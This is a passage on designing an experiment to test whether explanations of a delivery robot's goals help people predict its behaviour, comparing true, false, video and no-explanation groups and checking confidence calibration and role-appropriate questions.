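A better test would use an agent whose goals the researchers know and ask people what the agent will do when something changes. Suppose the delivery robot is on route C. One group reads the true explanation, that the robot is taking route C to bring a parcel to the café. Another reads an equally fluent but false explanation, that it is patrolling route C. A third watches a video of the robot for as long as the first two groups spend reading, and a fourth gets no explanation.

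Everyone then predicts what the robot will do if route C closes, or if the customer collects the parcel on the way. A delivery robot should look for another route in the first case and give up the trip in the second. Someone who believes it is on patrol would expect it to wait in the first case and carry on in the second. People who read the true explanation should therefore predict more accurately than those who read nothing, and people who read the false one should predict less accurately. If both groups of readers are equally satisfied, researchers can't use satisfaction to distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

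The researchers should also ask how sure people are of each prediction. Among the predictions that people give an 80% chance of being right, about 80% should be right. An explanation that raises people's confidence without improving their predictions makes them worse off, especially when they are deciding whether to let the robot continue unsupervised.

The questions should also match the person's job. An explanation that helps a café owner may be useless to an engineer, so averaging their results could hide the benefit of choosing the right level.
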